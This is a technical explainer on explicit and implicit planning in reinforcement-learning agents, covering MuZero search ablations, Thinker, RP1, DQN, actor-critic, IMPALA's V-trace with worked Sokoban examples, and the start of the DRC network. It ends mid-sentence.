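MuZero's plans are thus only partly readable. Anyone can list the simulated moves and their visit counts, but the model represents the states between them in a form that people can't read directly. Chung and colleagues' substitute model avoids this problem because it also learns to predict the board. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested a similar change in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, training MuZero's model to reconstruct observations as well. This made the model somewhat more accurate and usually sped up early learning, but the agent's overall performance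 and the role of search stayed much the same. Chung and colleagues' substitution therefore probably didn't turn MuZero into a fundamentally different planner, though their version has other modifications too.

### What search contributes

In the original experiments, the benefit of search depended heavily on the game. Longer searches made MuZero much stronger at Go. Across the 57 Atari games, they helped slightly up to about 100 simulations and not beyond that, and the agent played well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the network's prior. Search during training mattered more. On Ms. Pacman, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training objective with Q-learning and removed the search, keeping the network size and the amount of training the same. The agent then learned more slowly and reached a much lower final score. With search, MuZero learned this game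 well using only six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight possible actions.

Hamrick and colleagues separated these effects systematically. They trained variants of MuZero on eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a simplified Pacman with random mazes (Minipacman), Sokoban, Go on a 9 by 9 board, and three simulated bodies to control (Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid). Each variant used full search for only some of its purposes:

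- "One-Step" looked only one step ahead to compute its training targets and acted from the prior.
- "Learn" used full search to compute the training targets but acted from the prior.
- "Data" used full search to choose actions during training but computed its targets by looking one step ahead.
- "Learn+Data" used full search for both purposes during training, then acted from the prior when tested.

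The scores below run from 0 for an untrained network to 100 for the complete MuZero, which also searches at test time. The tasks that depended most on that search come first.

| Task | Learn+Data | Data | Learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 32.6 | 27.7 | −0.1 |
| 9x9 Go | 55.5 | 34.5 | 48.8 |
| Humanoid | 87.7 | 86.2 | 77.3 |
| Sokoban | 88.1 | 0.0 | 69.4 |
| Ms. Pacman | 92.5 | 57.7 | 46.0 |
| Cheetah | 94.8 | 75.7 | 88.8 |
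| Minipacman | 96.8 | 104.9 | 67.6 |
| Hero | 100.3 | 109.4 | 91.9 |
| Median | 90.3 | 66.7 | 68.5 |

The median for One-Step was 46.7. Using search during training accounts for most of the gap between that and 100, and searching at test time adds only about the last ten points. Hamrick and colleagues concluded that search helps mainly by supplying better targets and experience, and that in many standard environments it may not be worth the computation after training.

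However, the median hides large differences between tasks. Search at test time tripled the score in Acrobot, from 203 to 620, and raised the share of Go games won against a strong amateur-level program from 40% to 72%. Hamrick and colleagues count Sokoban among the tasks that did not benefit strongly, because the share of levels solved rose only from 85% to 97%. But the share of unsolved levels fell from 15% to 3%, so search solved four out of every five levels that the prior alone would have failed. That is a substantial benefit in a puzzle where a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The Sokoban row also shows that training targets matter a great deal there, since the Data variant, which lacked search-based targets, solved no levels.

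Hamrick and colleagues limited the search tree to a depth of 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps, or left it unlimited, and tested the resulting priors without search. Depth made little difference in most tasks. Deeper trees produced better policies in Sokoban and Go, although a depth of two gave reasonable results even in these games. In Minipacman, deeper trees made the policy worse. Using pUCT below the root mattered only in Go. In the other tasks, sampling simulated actions from the prior worked just as well.

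These results fit the way MuZero learns. A two-step search benefits from what the value function has learned about later steps, and the next round of training passes the improvement further back to earlier steps, much as Q-learning does. Over thousands of updates, shallow searches can therefore produce a policy that accounts for distant consequences.

More search at test time sometimes lowered scores. With 625 simulations per move, the median score over seven tasks (all but Go) was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the normal budget, although scores on Sokoban and Acrobot still improved slightly. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that small errors in the model add up over long simulated futures. But replacing the model with a perfect simulator produced only small gains in most tasks, so model errors can't be the whole explanation.

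Performance collapsed when the agent used breadth-first search, even with the perfect simulator. This cruder procedure tries every action at one depth before going deeper, ignores the prior and picks the action with the highest value. In Sokoban, five simulations are enough to try each of the five actions once, yet choosing the best-looking result was much worse than following the prior without any search. The value function was evidently another source of error, because it was unreliable for positions that the agent rarely reached. A good prior had been protecting the agent from these errors, whereas in the worked example correct values made up for a bad prior.

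For the Sokoban agent in these experiments, Hamrick and colleagues used DRC, the recurrent network that Chung and colleagues use as their example of an implicit planner, as MuZero's dynamics function. The same kind of network can therefore be an implicit planner by itself or the world model inside an explicit planner.

### Plans that depart from experience

He et al. asked whether MuZero's model is accurate enough to find policies better than the one that produced its training data. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. At many points in training, they chose a state and a sequence of actions, then compared the discounted rewards the model predicted with those the real environment would give.

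The model's predictions for the agent's own behaviour were nearly perfect a few steps ahead, but the errors grew over longer sequences. So the model was not fully value equivalent, as Grimm and colleagues define it, even for the policy that had generated its training data. The errors were also larger for action sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were badly wrong about the value of the better policies that the same agents learned later, and a search is unlikely to find a better policy if the model's estimate of its value is wrong.

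He and colleagues then removed the prior's guidance from the search by giving all actions equal probability. To isolate the model's contribution, they also estimated leaf values with random simulated play instead of the value network. This worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When they restored the prior, searching did better than the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, given enough simulations, but never in Breakout. They conclude that the prior both saves time and keeps the search among actions for which the model is fairly accurate.

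This finding casts doubt on the most generous assumption in the Sokoban example, that the network gives the right value to a move it considers unlikely. An agent that nearly always pushes the box has little experience of stepping down, so its model may predict the result poorly. Search corrects a bad prior only where the model and the values are better than the prior. If the step down had also returned 0, the same ten simulations would have ended with seven visits to the push and three to the step down, exactly matching the prior.

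He and colleagues seem to disagree with Hamrick and colleagues about how much search helps at the moment of action. In all three environments that He and colleagues tested, the complete MuZero, including its value network, did substantially better than the prior alone throughout training. They suggest that Hamrick and colleagues found a small benefit because the prior may already have been close to optimal by the end of training, leaving little for search to improve. The tasks also differed, and search helped a great deal in some of those that Hamrick and colleagues studied. At test time, search seems to be most useful when the network has not finished learning or when small mistakes greatly reduce performance.

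Both studies used small agents that each learned a single task, mostly in deterministic environments. He and colleagues also cite a 2021 paper by Danihelka and colleagues, who changed MuZero's search so that it played Go well with only two or four simulations. This result supports the view that small searches can be enough, but it also shows that results depend on how the search is done.

More recent work has extended the design. *OptionZero* (2025) adds learned options, which are longer stretches of behaviour that a search can treat as single steps. *Rollback* (2026) observes that earlier tree-search methods rely on exact simulators or compact hidden models, and turns to video world models that predict what a robot will observe next. An observer could watch such a model's simulated futures directly, which MuZero's hidden states don't allow. Neither paper repeats the experiments of 2020 and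 2023, so those figures are best read as measurements of the original design at a small scale.

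## Explicit planning with a learned search: Thinker

Chung and colleagues introduced Thinker in 2023. It lets the agent choose which future to simulate next, whereas MuZero uses a fixed search procedure. Every query to the world model is an action, so the agent learns what to simulate in the same way as it learns how to move. The design draws on a hypothesis from neuroscience that the brain plans by running actions through an internal model of the world instead of through the body.

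### Nineteen imagined steps and one real one

Thinker puts a wrapper around the environment, a layer of software that contains the world model and passes each of the agent's actions to either the model or the real game. The wrapped game is still a Markov decision process, but a longer one. In the main experiments, each real move takes a stage of $K = 20$ steps. The wrapper sends the first 19 actions to the world model, leaving the real game unchanged, and sends the twentieth to the real game.

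At each imagined step, the agent chooses an ordinary action, such as "up", and whether to reset afterwards. Its next imagined action continues from the predicted position unless it resets, which returns it to the real position. The wrapper forces a reset after five imagined actions in a row because a learned model may be unreliable further ahead.

Imagined steps bring no reward, even when the model predicts one. Otherwise the agent might stand still and collect reward for imagining good outcomes. The wrapper also spreads the discount over the stage by using $\gamma^{1/K}$ at each step. For Sokoban, where $\gamma = 0.97$, this is about 0.9985 per step and 0.97 per real move, so the agent maximises the same return as in the unwrapped game.

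The agent can learn from the nineteen imagined steps even though they earn no reward. Chung and colleagues tried adding a bonus for imagined steps that improved on the best return found so far, but it only slightly sped up early learning. They suggest that the agent's own value estimate already serves the same purpose. If the estimate rises when the agent imagines a promising line of play, actor-critic training can reinforce that imagined action without waiting for a real reward.

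### What the agent receives while planning

Nineteen imagined boards, each a colour image of 80 by 80 pixels, would amount to 364,800 numbers. The wrapper instead summarises the tree of imagined futures in a short list called the tree representation, which for Sokoban's five actions has 79 numbers. It describes only two positions, the real one at the root of the tree and the one that the agent has just imagined. For each of them, it contains:

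- the predicted reward and value, and the action that led there;
- the probabilities that a base policy, which acts without searching, gives to each action;
- the average return, the highest return and the number of visits for each action tried from there.

The rest of the list is mostly bookkeeping, such as the current step within the stage. The agent also receives the world model's hidden state for the position it has just imagined.

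The averages and visit counts also guide MCTS, but Thinker has no prescribed formula for combining them. They still give the agent considerable handcrafted help. When Chung and colleagues removed the statistics about returns and visits, the agent learned more slowly and ended slightly worse. Removing only its memory made no notable difference, but with neither, the agent failed to learn to plan because it could not recall its earlier rollouts. It also failed without the base policy and its values.

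### The dual network

The world model consists of two recurrent networks, so Chung and colleagues call it the dual network. The first takes the real position and a sequence of actions, and predicts the future boards, the rewards and the probability that the episode ends. The second takes the same input and the predicted boards, and predicts values and the base policy. If the predicted boards are poor, the second network can learn to ignore them and use only the real position and the actions.

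Both networks learn from real play. The base policy learns to imitate the probabilities with which the agent chose its real moves after planning, so it learns from the results of the search, much as MuZero's prior learns from visit counts. The value targets combine real rewards with the average return of a later search.

In the Atari game Breakout, a model trained by comparing predicted and real frames pixel by pixel drew almost perfect pictures but left out the ball, which covers only a few pixels. Chung and colleagues therefore pass both frames through the second network's encoder and compare the results, which gives more weight to whatever matters for values and actions. The predicted frames were still readable, so an observer can watch Thinker's imagined futures as pictures.

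### One planning phase in Sokoban

In the small level used earlier, the push to the right makes the level unsolvable, and the solution is down, right, up, left, up, right. The table shows one way a well-trained agent could spend its 19 imagined steps on this level. It assumes correct predictions and $\gamma = 0.9$, as before.

| Imagined steps | Actions | Why the rollout ends | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
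| 1 | right | the agent resets, since the box is stuck | 0 |
| 2–6 | down, right, up, left, up | depth limit | 0.59 |
| 7–11 | left, down, right, up, left | depth limit | 0.53 |
| 12–16 | up, down, down, right, up | depth limit | 0.48 |
| 17–19 | down, right, up | no imagined steps left | 0.59 |

The second rollout stops one move before the solution, so the model never predicts the reward. The value of the last imagined position accounts for it instead. This value is 1, because the next push solves the level, and discounting it over five moves gives 0.59. At the twentieth step, the statistics at the root favour "down", and the agent makes that move on the real board. A new stage then begins, and the wrapper keeps the part of the tree that is still relevant, though Chung and colleagues found that this hardly affects performance.

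The paper also illustrates a stage from a trained agent on a level with four boxes. The agent imagined four rollouts, which pushed different boxes towards targets, then followed the third for its next five real moves, probably because that rollout had a high predicted return. But the agent doesn't have to carry out any rollout it has imagined. It imagines rollouts only to choose its next real move well, so a rollout that shows it what to avoid can be as useful as one it intends to follow.

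### Why the wrapper makes the agent a planner

Chung and colleagues trained Thinker with the actor-critic algorithm from IMPALA, which has no component for planning. On ordinary Sokoban, the same algorithm with a similar network solved 56.7% of levels after 50 million frames, compared with 94.5% on the wrapped game. Thinker is therefore an explicit planner because of the wrapper, not the learning rule.

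The wrapper ensures that the agent queries the model before every move, but the agent can ignore the model's predictions when it chooses the move. In MuZero, the search's visit counts determine the action, so the code is enough to show that planning affects the move. Showing this for Thinker requires an experiment. When Chung and colleagues replaced the imagined actions with random ones, performance fell significantly. They also varied the number of imagined steps given to a trained agent and found that planning still helped a good deal at the end of training.

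The wrapper alone doesn't help either. With $K = 1$, the agent receives the model's value estimates but cannot imagine any steps. It did worse than on the unwrapped game. Chung and colleagues suspect that it relied too heavily on those estimates, since hiding them at random a fifth of the time removed the deficit. With one imagined step per move, the agent did better than on the unwrapped game, and nine steps worked as well as 19.

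### Results on Sokoban and Atari

The table gives the share of Sokoban levels that each agent solved at two points in training.

| Agent | 20 million frames | 50 million frames |
|---|---|---|
| Thinker | 88% | 95% |
| DRC, original results | 80% | 93% |
| DRC, retrained by Chung and colleagues | 68% | 92% |
| IMPALA with a ResNet | 14% | 45% |
| I2A | 21% | 43% |
| Dreamer-v3 | 12% | 32% |
| MuZero | 0% | 21% |
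| Value Iteration Network | 12% | 21% |
| ATreeC | 1% | 3% |

Dreamer-v3 uses its world model to train a policy and does not search when it acts. Chung and colleagues ran Thinker, Dreamer-v3 and one of the two DRC versions themselves, and took the other figures from earlier papers, which usually trained their agents for at least 500 million frames. The table therefore compares how quickly the agents learn Sokoban, and is only weak evidence of how well they play after longer training. Thinker's early lead over DRC shrinks to two or three percentage points by 50 million frames.

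Thinker's lead also requires more computing time. On a machine with two A100 graphics processors, training took about one day for the unwrapped agent, two for DRC and seven for Thinker. A version of Thinker without memory took three days and performed about as well. Dreamer-v3 took eight days, and MuZero took ten with 100 simulations per move.

Chung and colleagues trained Thinker on the 57 Atari games for 200 million frames. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score, Thinker's median score was 261%, compared with 102% for the same algorithm on the unwrapped games. Rainbow, a strong model-free agent, scored 223%, and LASER, another actor-critic agent, scored 431%. Thinker's base policy reached 160% by itself, so searching before each move seems to have contributed much of the gain.

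The results varied widely between games. In the shooting game Chopper Command, Thinker scored 843,973 points and the unwrapped agent 1,046. In Asterix, the unwrapped agent scored more than three times as much as Thinker. Chung and colleagues think that planning helps most in games with fast-moving objects and least in games where a single action changes little, because five imagined actions then don't reach a new situation. They tuned the settings only on Sokoban and trained a single agent for most Atari games. In Battle Zone, one of the five games with three runs, the scores were 78,740, 34,460 and 31,110, so results for individual games may depend heavily on chance.

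### What kind of search the agent learned

Chung and colleagues found that the trained Sokoban agent searches narrowly and deeply. It tends to continue a line of play until it turns out badly or reaches the depth limit, whereas MCTS returns to the root after each new position. The agent considers both returns and visits when it picks a real move, and the highest return found is the best single indicator of its choice. MCTS chose the most visited moves, and only about half of those also had the highest return.

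MCTS using the agent's learned world model needed 1,280 simulations per move to match the agent's performance with a stage of 20 steps. This comparison somewhat favours the learned search, because the agent also received the model's hidden states, which contain a lot of information about the board. Part of its skill may therefore have come from recognising good moves without searching for them.

A separate experiment removed this advantage. Chung and colleagues gave the agent a perfect simulator, a fixed base policy barely better than random play, and only the tree representation as input. With $K = 10$, it did about as well as MCTS with 60 simulations, or as trying every sequence of three actions, which takes 155 simulations. With $K = 40$, it did better than trying every sequence of five actions, which takes 3,905. This is the clearest evidence that the agent learned an efficient search.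 It still solved fewer than 30% of levels, because no search of this size could make up for such a poor base policy.

### Earlier designs that learned part of the search

Parts of the search were already learned in three designs from 2017 and 2018. *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Weber, Racanière and colleagues, 2017) introduced I2A. *Learning to Search with MCTSnets* (Guez, Weber and colleagues, 2018) turned the components of MCTS into neural networks. Of the three designs, the Imagination-Based Planner, from *Learning model-based planning from scratch* (2017), gave the agent the most control over how to organise its search.

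| Design | Fixed | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| I2A | one rollout per possible first action; the rollouts' length; a world model trained beforehand | how to continue, interpret and use the rollouts |
| MCTSnet | the order of MCTS (descend to a new position, evaluate it, update the path back); a given simulator | what to store about each position, which branch to follow, how to update, what to play |
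| Imagination-Based Planner | a cost for imagining | the world model; whether to imagine or act, from which imagined position, and with which action |
| Thinker | 19 imagined steps per move; the depth limit; resets only to the real position; the summary statistics | the world model; what to imagine, when to reset, what to play |

In I2A, a second small network imitates the agent's policy and chooses the actions within each rollout. Another network, the rollout encoder, condenses each rollout into a code, which the agent combines with information taken directly from the real board. After a billion steps of actor-critic training, I2A solved 85% of Sokoban levels with five-step rollouts, whereas a standard model-free agent solved under 60% and a larger one 70%. Rollouts of 15 steps raised I2A's result above 90% but made it much slower.

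The encoder is useful because a learned model makes mistakes. Weber and colleagues gave I2A a poor world model that duplicated or lost objects as its rollouts went on, and I2A did about as well as before. A version that only added up predicted rewards and values did much worse with this model. I2A had evidently learned to ignore the unreliable parts of its rollouts.

MCTSnet stores a vector at each position in the tree, where MCTS would store a visit count and an average. Guez and colleagues trained it by supervised learning on examples of the right move, and on Sokoban it significantly outperformed ordinary MCTS in small searches. The hardest part of training MCTSnet was determining which of the many branch choices within a search deserved credit for the final move. Thinker has the same problem and uses the actor-critic algorithm to handle it.

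Unlike Thinker, the Imagination-Based Planner can stop imagining at any point and return to any position it has imagined. According to Moerland and colleagues, it needs the penalty for imagining so that it doesn't plan forever, and it did learn both how to plan and for how long. However, it was tested on a continuous control problem and a maze, which are simpler than Sokoban. Chung and colleagues attribute Thinker's success in harder environments partly to the value predictions and summaries that the earlier planner lacked. They claim to be the first to show an agent learning to plan with a learned model in complex environments, but this depends on excluding I2A, which they do because its pattern of rollouts is handcrafted. The exclusion is reasonable, since I2A's rollouts imitate its usual behaviour and it never learns which futures are worth examining.

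### Learning to improve a whole plan: RP1

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) describes RP1, a newer system that learns a different part of planning by training a network to revise a complete plan. RP1 controls simulated bodies and robot arms whose actions are continuous quantities such as forces. It starts with a plan of 25 actions, all set to zero, and runs it through a frozen world model. A learned critic estimates how far the predicted end state is from the goal, and the system computes how a small change to each action would alter this estimate. The network uses this information to produce a better plan. After eight revisions, RP1 carries out all 25 actions before it plans again.

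RP1 uses nine rollouts per decision, one for the initial plan and one for each revision. Sommer and Schilling compare it with the cross-entropy method, a standard planner that runs for 30 rounds. In each round it samples 300 plans and keeps the best 30, then samples the next round's plans around those. This takes 9,000 rollouts per decision, which gives the reported thousandfold reduction.

The ratio depends heavily on the standard planner's budget. Sommer and Schilling tested how many revisions RP1 needs, but took that budget from earlier work without checking whether fewer rollouts would do. If 900 had been enough, the reduction would have been a hundredfold. The two other learned planners in the comparison use 256 rollouts, about 28 times as many as RP1. Each RP1 rollout also takes more computation, because the system has to calculate backwards through the model to find out how each action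 matters. In measured time, RP1 was still 13 times faster than the cross-entropy method for a single planner and 67 times faster when 50 planners shared one graphics processor.

RP1's speed did not lower its success rates. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube to a nearby goal, RP1 succeeded in 92.7% of attempts with one of the two world models, compared with 80.0% for the cross-entropy method with the same critic. (Doing nothing succeeded in 56%, because some cubes start close enough to their goals.) In a simple navigation task with nearby goals, both reached 100% with that model. But unlike the cross-entropy method, RP1 must be retrained for every world model and planning distance. It can also exploit the model's errors. Some of its failures occurred because a model wrongly predicted that the cube would stick to the arm after a missed grasp.

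Sommer and Schilling do not count Thinker as the same kind of planner as RP1, because Thinker's imagined futures inform a policy that then picks one action, whereas RP1 improves the plan itself. Both are explicit planners under the rule. However, an observer can read RP1's next 25 actions directly from its final plan, while Thinker's rollouts are only evidence of what it may do.

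## Model-free training and the agents classed as non-planners: IMPALA

An agent without a world model has no simulated future states to use when it chooses a move. The IMPALA agent passes the current Sokoban board through its network once, gets a probability for each action, and moves. It keeps nothing from this computation for the next turn.

Such a reactive policy can still avoid a move that would ruin the level much later, because training has already adjusted its weights. In the small level used earlier, a trained network might give the fatal push to the right a probability of 1% without having to compute that the box would get stuck. During training, pushes like this one led to low returns, and the algorithm made them less likely each time.

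### Learning values: Q-learning and DQN

OpenAI divides model-free methods into two main families, Q-learning and policy optimisation. Q-learning trains an estimate of each action's value, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The simple version described earlier stores a separate number for every state and action, which is impossible in a game with billions of positions. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced this table with a convolutional network, the deep Q-network or DQN. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the squared error

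$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\big)^2\Big]$$

where $\theta^-$ is an older copy of the weights. Say that in the small Sokoban level the network values the step down at 0.40 and the best move after it at 0.66. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and no immediate reward, the target is $0.9 \times 0.66$, or 0.59, so training raises the estimate of 0.40 towards 0.59. The later reward affects the opening move only through such corrections.

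To act, DQN takes in the last four frames of the game and outputs the values of all actions in a single pass. In a game with six actions, it compares six numbers and takes the largest, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning (2026)* explains. It therefore compares alternatives, but has only one number for each, without a sequence of events that might follow. During training, it sometimes picks random actions to discover better ones.

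DQN stores its most recent million frames and learns from random samples of them, a technique called experience replay. Consecutive frames are too similar to make good training data. Learning only from the newest ones can also create a feedback loop, because an agent that currently prefers to go left collects data mostly from the left side of the screen. Replay resembles background planning, since the agent learns from something other than its current situation, but the stored frames are not a model. They contain only the results of actions the agent took, so the agent can't use them to look up what another action would have done.

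The first DQN outperformed all earlier learning methods on six of seven Atari games and beat an expert human player on three. A 2015 version copied its weights into the target-network weights $\theta^-$ only periodically, so that the targets would not shift with every update. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics (2026)*, this version exceeded human-level performance on 29 of 49 games.

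### Learning a policy: actor-critic

Policy optimisation adjusts the action probabilities directly. Actor-critic methods do this with two outputs, a policy (the actor) and an estimate $V(s)$ of the state's value (the critic). The best-known example is A3C, which Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained with many copies of the agent playing in parallel. It changes the policy's weights in the direction

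$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, A_t, \qquad A_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$$

The first factor is the change to the weights that would make action $a_t$ more likely. The second, the advantage, measures how much better the next $k$ steps went than the critic predicted. The update makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

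Suppose the critic assigns a value of 0.5 to the opening position of the small Sokoban level and correctly assigns 0 to the position after the fatal push. The push then has an advantage of −0.5, while the step down, worth 0.59, has an advantage of 0.09. If the four moves start equally likely and training adjusts their raw scores directly with a step size of 1, one update after the fatal push lowers its probability from 25% to 17% and raises each of the others to 28%. A real network uses the same weights for every board, so the update also changes how likely the agent is to make similar pushes elsewhere.

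Adding up rewards over several steps speeds up learning. With one-step Q-learning, the opening move of the six-move solution gained value only after the sixth success. With $k = 6$, the first success gives that move a return of $0.9^5$, or 0.59. The agent uses the critic's estimate only during training, because it needs only the policy's probabilities to act.

OpenAI considers policy optimisation more stable than Q-learning because it directly optimises what the designers want. Q-learning can learn more from each piece of experience because it can reuse old data, whereas policy optimisation usually needs data from the current policy. This requirement becomes a problem when hundreds of machines collect the data.

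### Many actors and one learner

*IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) divides the work between many programs called actors, which play the game, and a central learner, which trains the network. An actor copies the learner's latest policy, plays a fixed number of steps (100 in the experiments with 3D mazes and other DeepMind Lab tasks), and sends the learner its observations, actions, rewards and action probabilities. The learner updates its weights on batches of experience from many actors.

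In the usual distributed version of A3C, each worker calculates and sends weight updates. IMPALA's actors send raw experience instead, so a single graphics processor can handle it in large batches. The largest setup processed 250,000 frames per second, more than 30 times as many as A3C on one machine.

The learner keeps updating while an actor plays its 100 steps, so by the time this experience reaches the front of the queue, the learner's policy $\pi$ may be several updates ahead of the actor's policy $\mu$. If $\mu$ chose a move 80% of the time in some position and $\pi$ now chooses it only 40% of the time, the batch contains twice as many examples of that move as $\pi$ would have produced. V-trace, IMPALA's correction method, corrects for this by weighting the experience by the ratio $\pi/\mu$.

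### A V-trace target with numbers

For each state, V-trace calculates a target that the critic should move towards:

$$v_t = V(s_t) + \sum_{k=t}^{t+n-1} \gamma^{k-t} \left(\prod_{i=t}^{k-1} c_i\right) \rho_k \big(r_k + \gamma V(s_{k+1}) - V(s_k)\big)$$

$$\rho_k = \min\left(\bar\rho,\ \frac{\pi(a_k \mid s_k)}{\mu(a_k \mid s_k)}\right), \qquad c_i = \min\left(\bar c,\ \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid s_i)}\right)$$

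The last bracket in the target is the critic's error at step $k$, which measures how much better or worse the step turned out than the critic predicted. V-trace multiplies this error by $\rho_k$ and by the product of all the $c$ values between the state being evaluated and step $k$, which is 1 for the first step. If the two policies are identical and both limits are at least 1, every weight is 1 and the target is an ordinary $n$-step return.

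In the small Sokoban level, the last three moves of the solution are left, up and right, and only the final push earns a reward of 1. Suppose an actor makes these moves, both clipping limits $\bar\rho$ and $\bar c$ are 1, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The probabilities and the critic's values below are invented.

| Move | $\mu$ | $\pi$ | $\pi/\mu$ | $\rho$ and $c$ | Critic's value before the move | Critic's error | Error times $\rho$ |
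|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| up | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| right | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The target for the position before "left" is

$$0.5 + 0.04 + 0.9 \times 1 \times 0.06 + 0.81 \times 1 \times 0.5 \times 0.20 = 0.675$$

Without the correction, the target would be 0.81, the discounted return the actor received. V-trace sets a lower target because the learner now chooses "up" only half as often as the actor did, so the actor's success is weaker evidence of how well the learner would do.

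The learner also uses these targets to change the policy. It replaces A3C's advantage with

$$\rho_t\big(r_t + \gamma v_{t+1} - V(s_t)\big)$$

For "left", the target for the next position is 0.75, which gives $0.9 \times 0.75 - 0.5$, or 0.175. The learner therefore makes "left" more likely in this position.

The limit $\bar\rho$ determines which policy's values the critic learns. Without a limit, it learns the values of the learner's policy $\pi$, but with a finite limit it learns those of a policy between $\pi$ and the actors' policy $\mu$, with probabilities proportional to $\min(\bar\rho\mu, \pi)$. For example, if a position has two moves, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 under $\mu$ and 0.4 and 0.6 under $\pi$, the intermediate policy for $\bar\rho = 1$ gives them 0.67 and 0.33.

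The limit $\bar c$ determines how strongly a later error can change the value of an earlier state. Espeholt and colleagues prove that, when the values are stored in a table, $\bar c$ affects how fast the critic learns but not the values it ends up with. Clipping matters more here because V-trace multiplies the $c$ values together. Without clipping, twenty ratios of 1.5 in a row would multiply a later error by more than 3,300, and a few unusual games could dominate training.

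Espeholt and colleagues set both limits to 1, so the two weights were equal in practice. Their tests show that some correction is needed. On a DeepMind Lab task about finding goals in a maze, V-trace scored 229 and training without any correction scored 95. On a fruit-collecting task, the scores were 44 and 16. A simpler method that corrected only the policy update did about as well as V-trace when the lag was small. When half of each batch came from stored experience, V-trace did better on four of five tasks.

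### Foresight in familiar and unfamiliar positions

The trained policy needs none of this machinery, yet its behaviour can look far-sighted. It can recognise corner traps by their appearance. It can also walk around a box to reach the correct side, even though the first steps of the detour bring no reward, if training has credited those steps with the eventual result.

New combinations of familiar patterns are harder for a reactive policy. In the version of Sokoban that Guez and colleagues used, pushing a box onto a target earns 1 and finishing the level earns 10. A push onto the nearest target may look good in almost every training level, but on a new board the same push may block the only route to another target. A reactive policy has to recognise this problem in one pass, with no more computation than it uses for an easy position. Guez and colleagues expect simple networks to predict such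 problems poorly when there are a huge number of possible arrangements, while a planning algorithm can search from the current position.

The policy can correct a reversible mistake by responding to the new board, but mistakes in Sokoban are often irreversible. An agent that makes a fatal error on 1% of critical pushes will fail about 18% of levels with twenty such pushes.

The results from DeepMind Lab only weakly support this explanation. Espeholt and colleagues trained a single agent on 30 tasks, two of them mazes with "irreversible path" in their names. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human's score, the agent scored 30% and 46% on these mazes, compared with an average of 49% across all tasks. It also scored 0% on a visual search task, so irreversible choices were not its only difficulty.

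### The agent labelled a non-planner

Chung and colleagues chose IMPALA to represent non-planners because it is popular and takes little compute. Training took about a day on one graphics processor, compared with seven for their MuZero. They used the larger of the two networks from the IMPALA paper, which has 15 convolutional layers and 1.6 million parameters, but left out its LSTM, a recurrent component that carries information from one step to the next. Espeholt and colleagues had also left it out for Atari games.

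A Sokoban agent can see the whole board, so it doesn't need memory to know where the boxes are. Without memory, though, it can't continue a line of reasoning from one move to the next and would have to work out any plan again from each new board. Chung and colleagues also had their trained agents always take the most probable action. A memoryless agent that acts this way repeats its earlier move whenever it returns to the same board, and in a deterministic game it then repeats the same loop until time runs out. A planner can get stuck in loops too, but one with memory could detect the repetition.

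Chung and colleagues give actor-critic and Q-learning as examples of non-planning methods. But "non-planner" means only that an agent shows no planning-like behaviour, and DRC learns with the same V-trace formula as IMPALA. The label can therefore only be a finding about particular trained agents.

Poor play does not establish that an agent is a non-planner, because an agent can plan badly or with a poor model. MuZero, for example, plans but scored low on Sokoban in the Thinker comparison. Lack of memory does not rule out planning within a single pass either, since 15 layers allow a fair amount of step-by-step computation, and the ResNet with preliminary signs of planning also had no memory. Chung and colleagues measured how predictable their IMPALA agents were, but did not separately test whether they planned. The non-planner label is a reasonable working assumption for a memoryless network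 after 25 million steps, but it is weaker as a claim about every agent IMPALA can train.

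## Implicit planning in a recurrent network: DRC and its behavioural tests

DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) learns with the same model-free algorithm as the IMPALA agent, including V-trace, but its network does several rounds of computation before each move and remembers the results. An LSTM is a recurrent network that learns what to store in its memory and what to erase, and a ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose memory is arranged as a grid. Guez and colleagues wanted a network flexible enough to learn its own planning procedure, so they built DRC from these standard parts and included no structure resembling a search algorithm.

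### How the network computes a move

In Sokoban, DRC receives a colour image of 80 by 80 pixels. Convolutional layers convert it into a grid of 10 by 10 cells, one for each square of the board (outer walls included), with 32 numbers per cell. This encoded board, $i_t$, goes into a stack of $D$ ConvLSTM layers. Each layer $d$ has a memory $c_d$ and an output $h_d$, both grids of the same size, and updates them like this:

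$$c_d \leftarrow F_d \odot c_d + I_d \odot \tilde{c}_d, \qquad h_d \leftarrow O_d \odot \tanh(c_d)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and $\tilde{c}_d$ is proposed new content. The gates $F_d$, $I_d$ and $O_d$ contain numbers between 0 and 1, which set how much of the old memory the layer keeps, how much new content it adds and how much of the result it outputs. If an entry in memory is 0.8, and the layer keeps 90% of it and adds half of a proposed −0.4, the new entry is 0.52. The layer computes its gates and its proposal from the encoded board, its own previous output and the output of the layer below. (The bottom layer uses the top layer's previous output instead.)

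One pass through all $D$ layers is an internal tick. If $s$ stands for the memories and outputs of all the layers, and $f_\theta$ for one tick, then a move with $N$ ticks is

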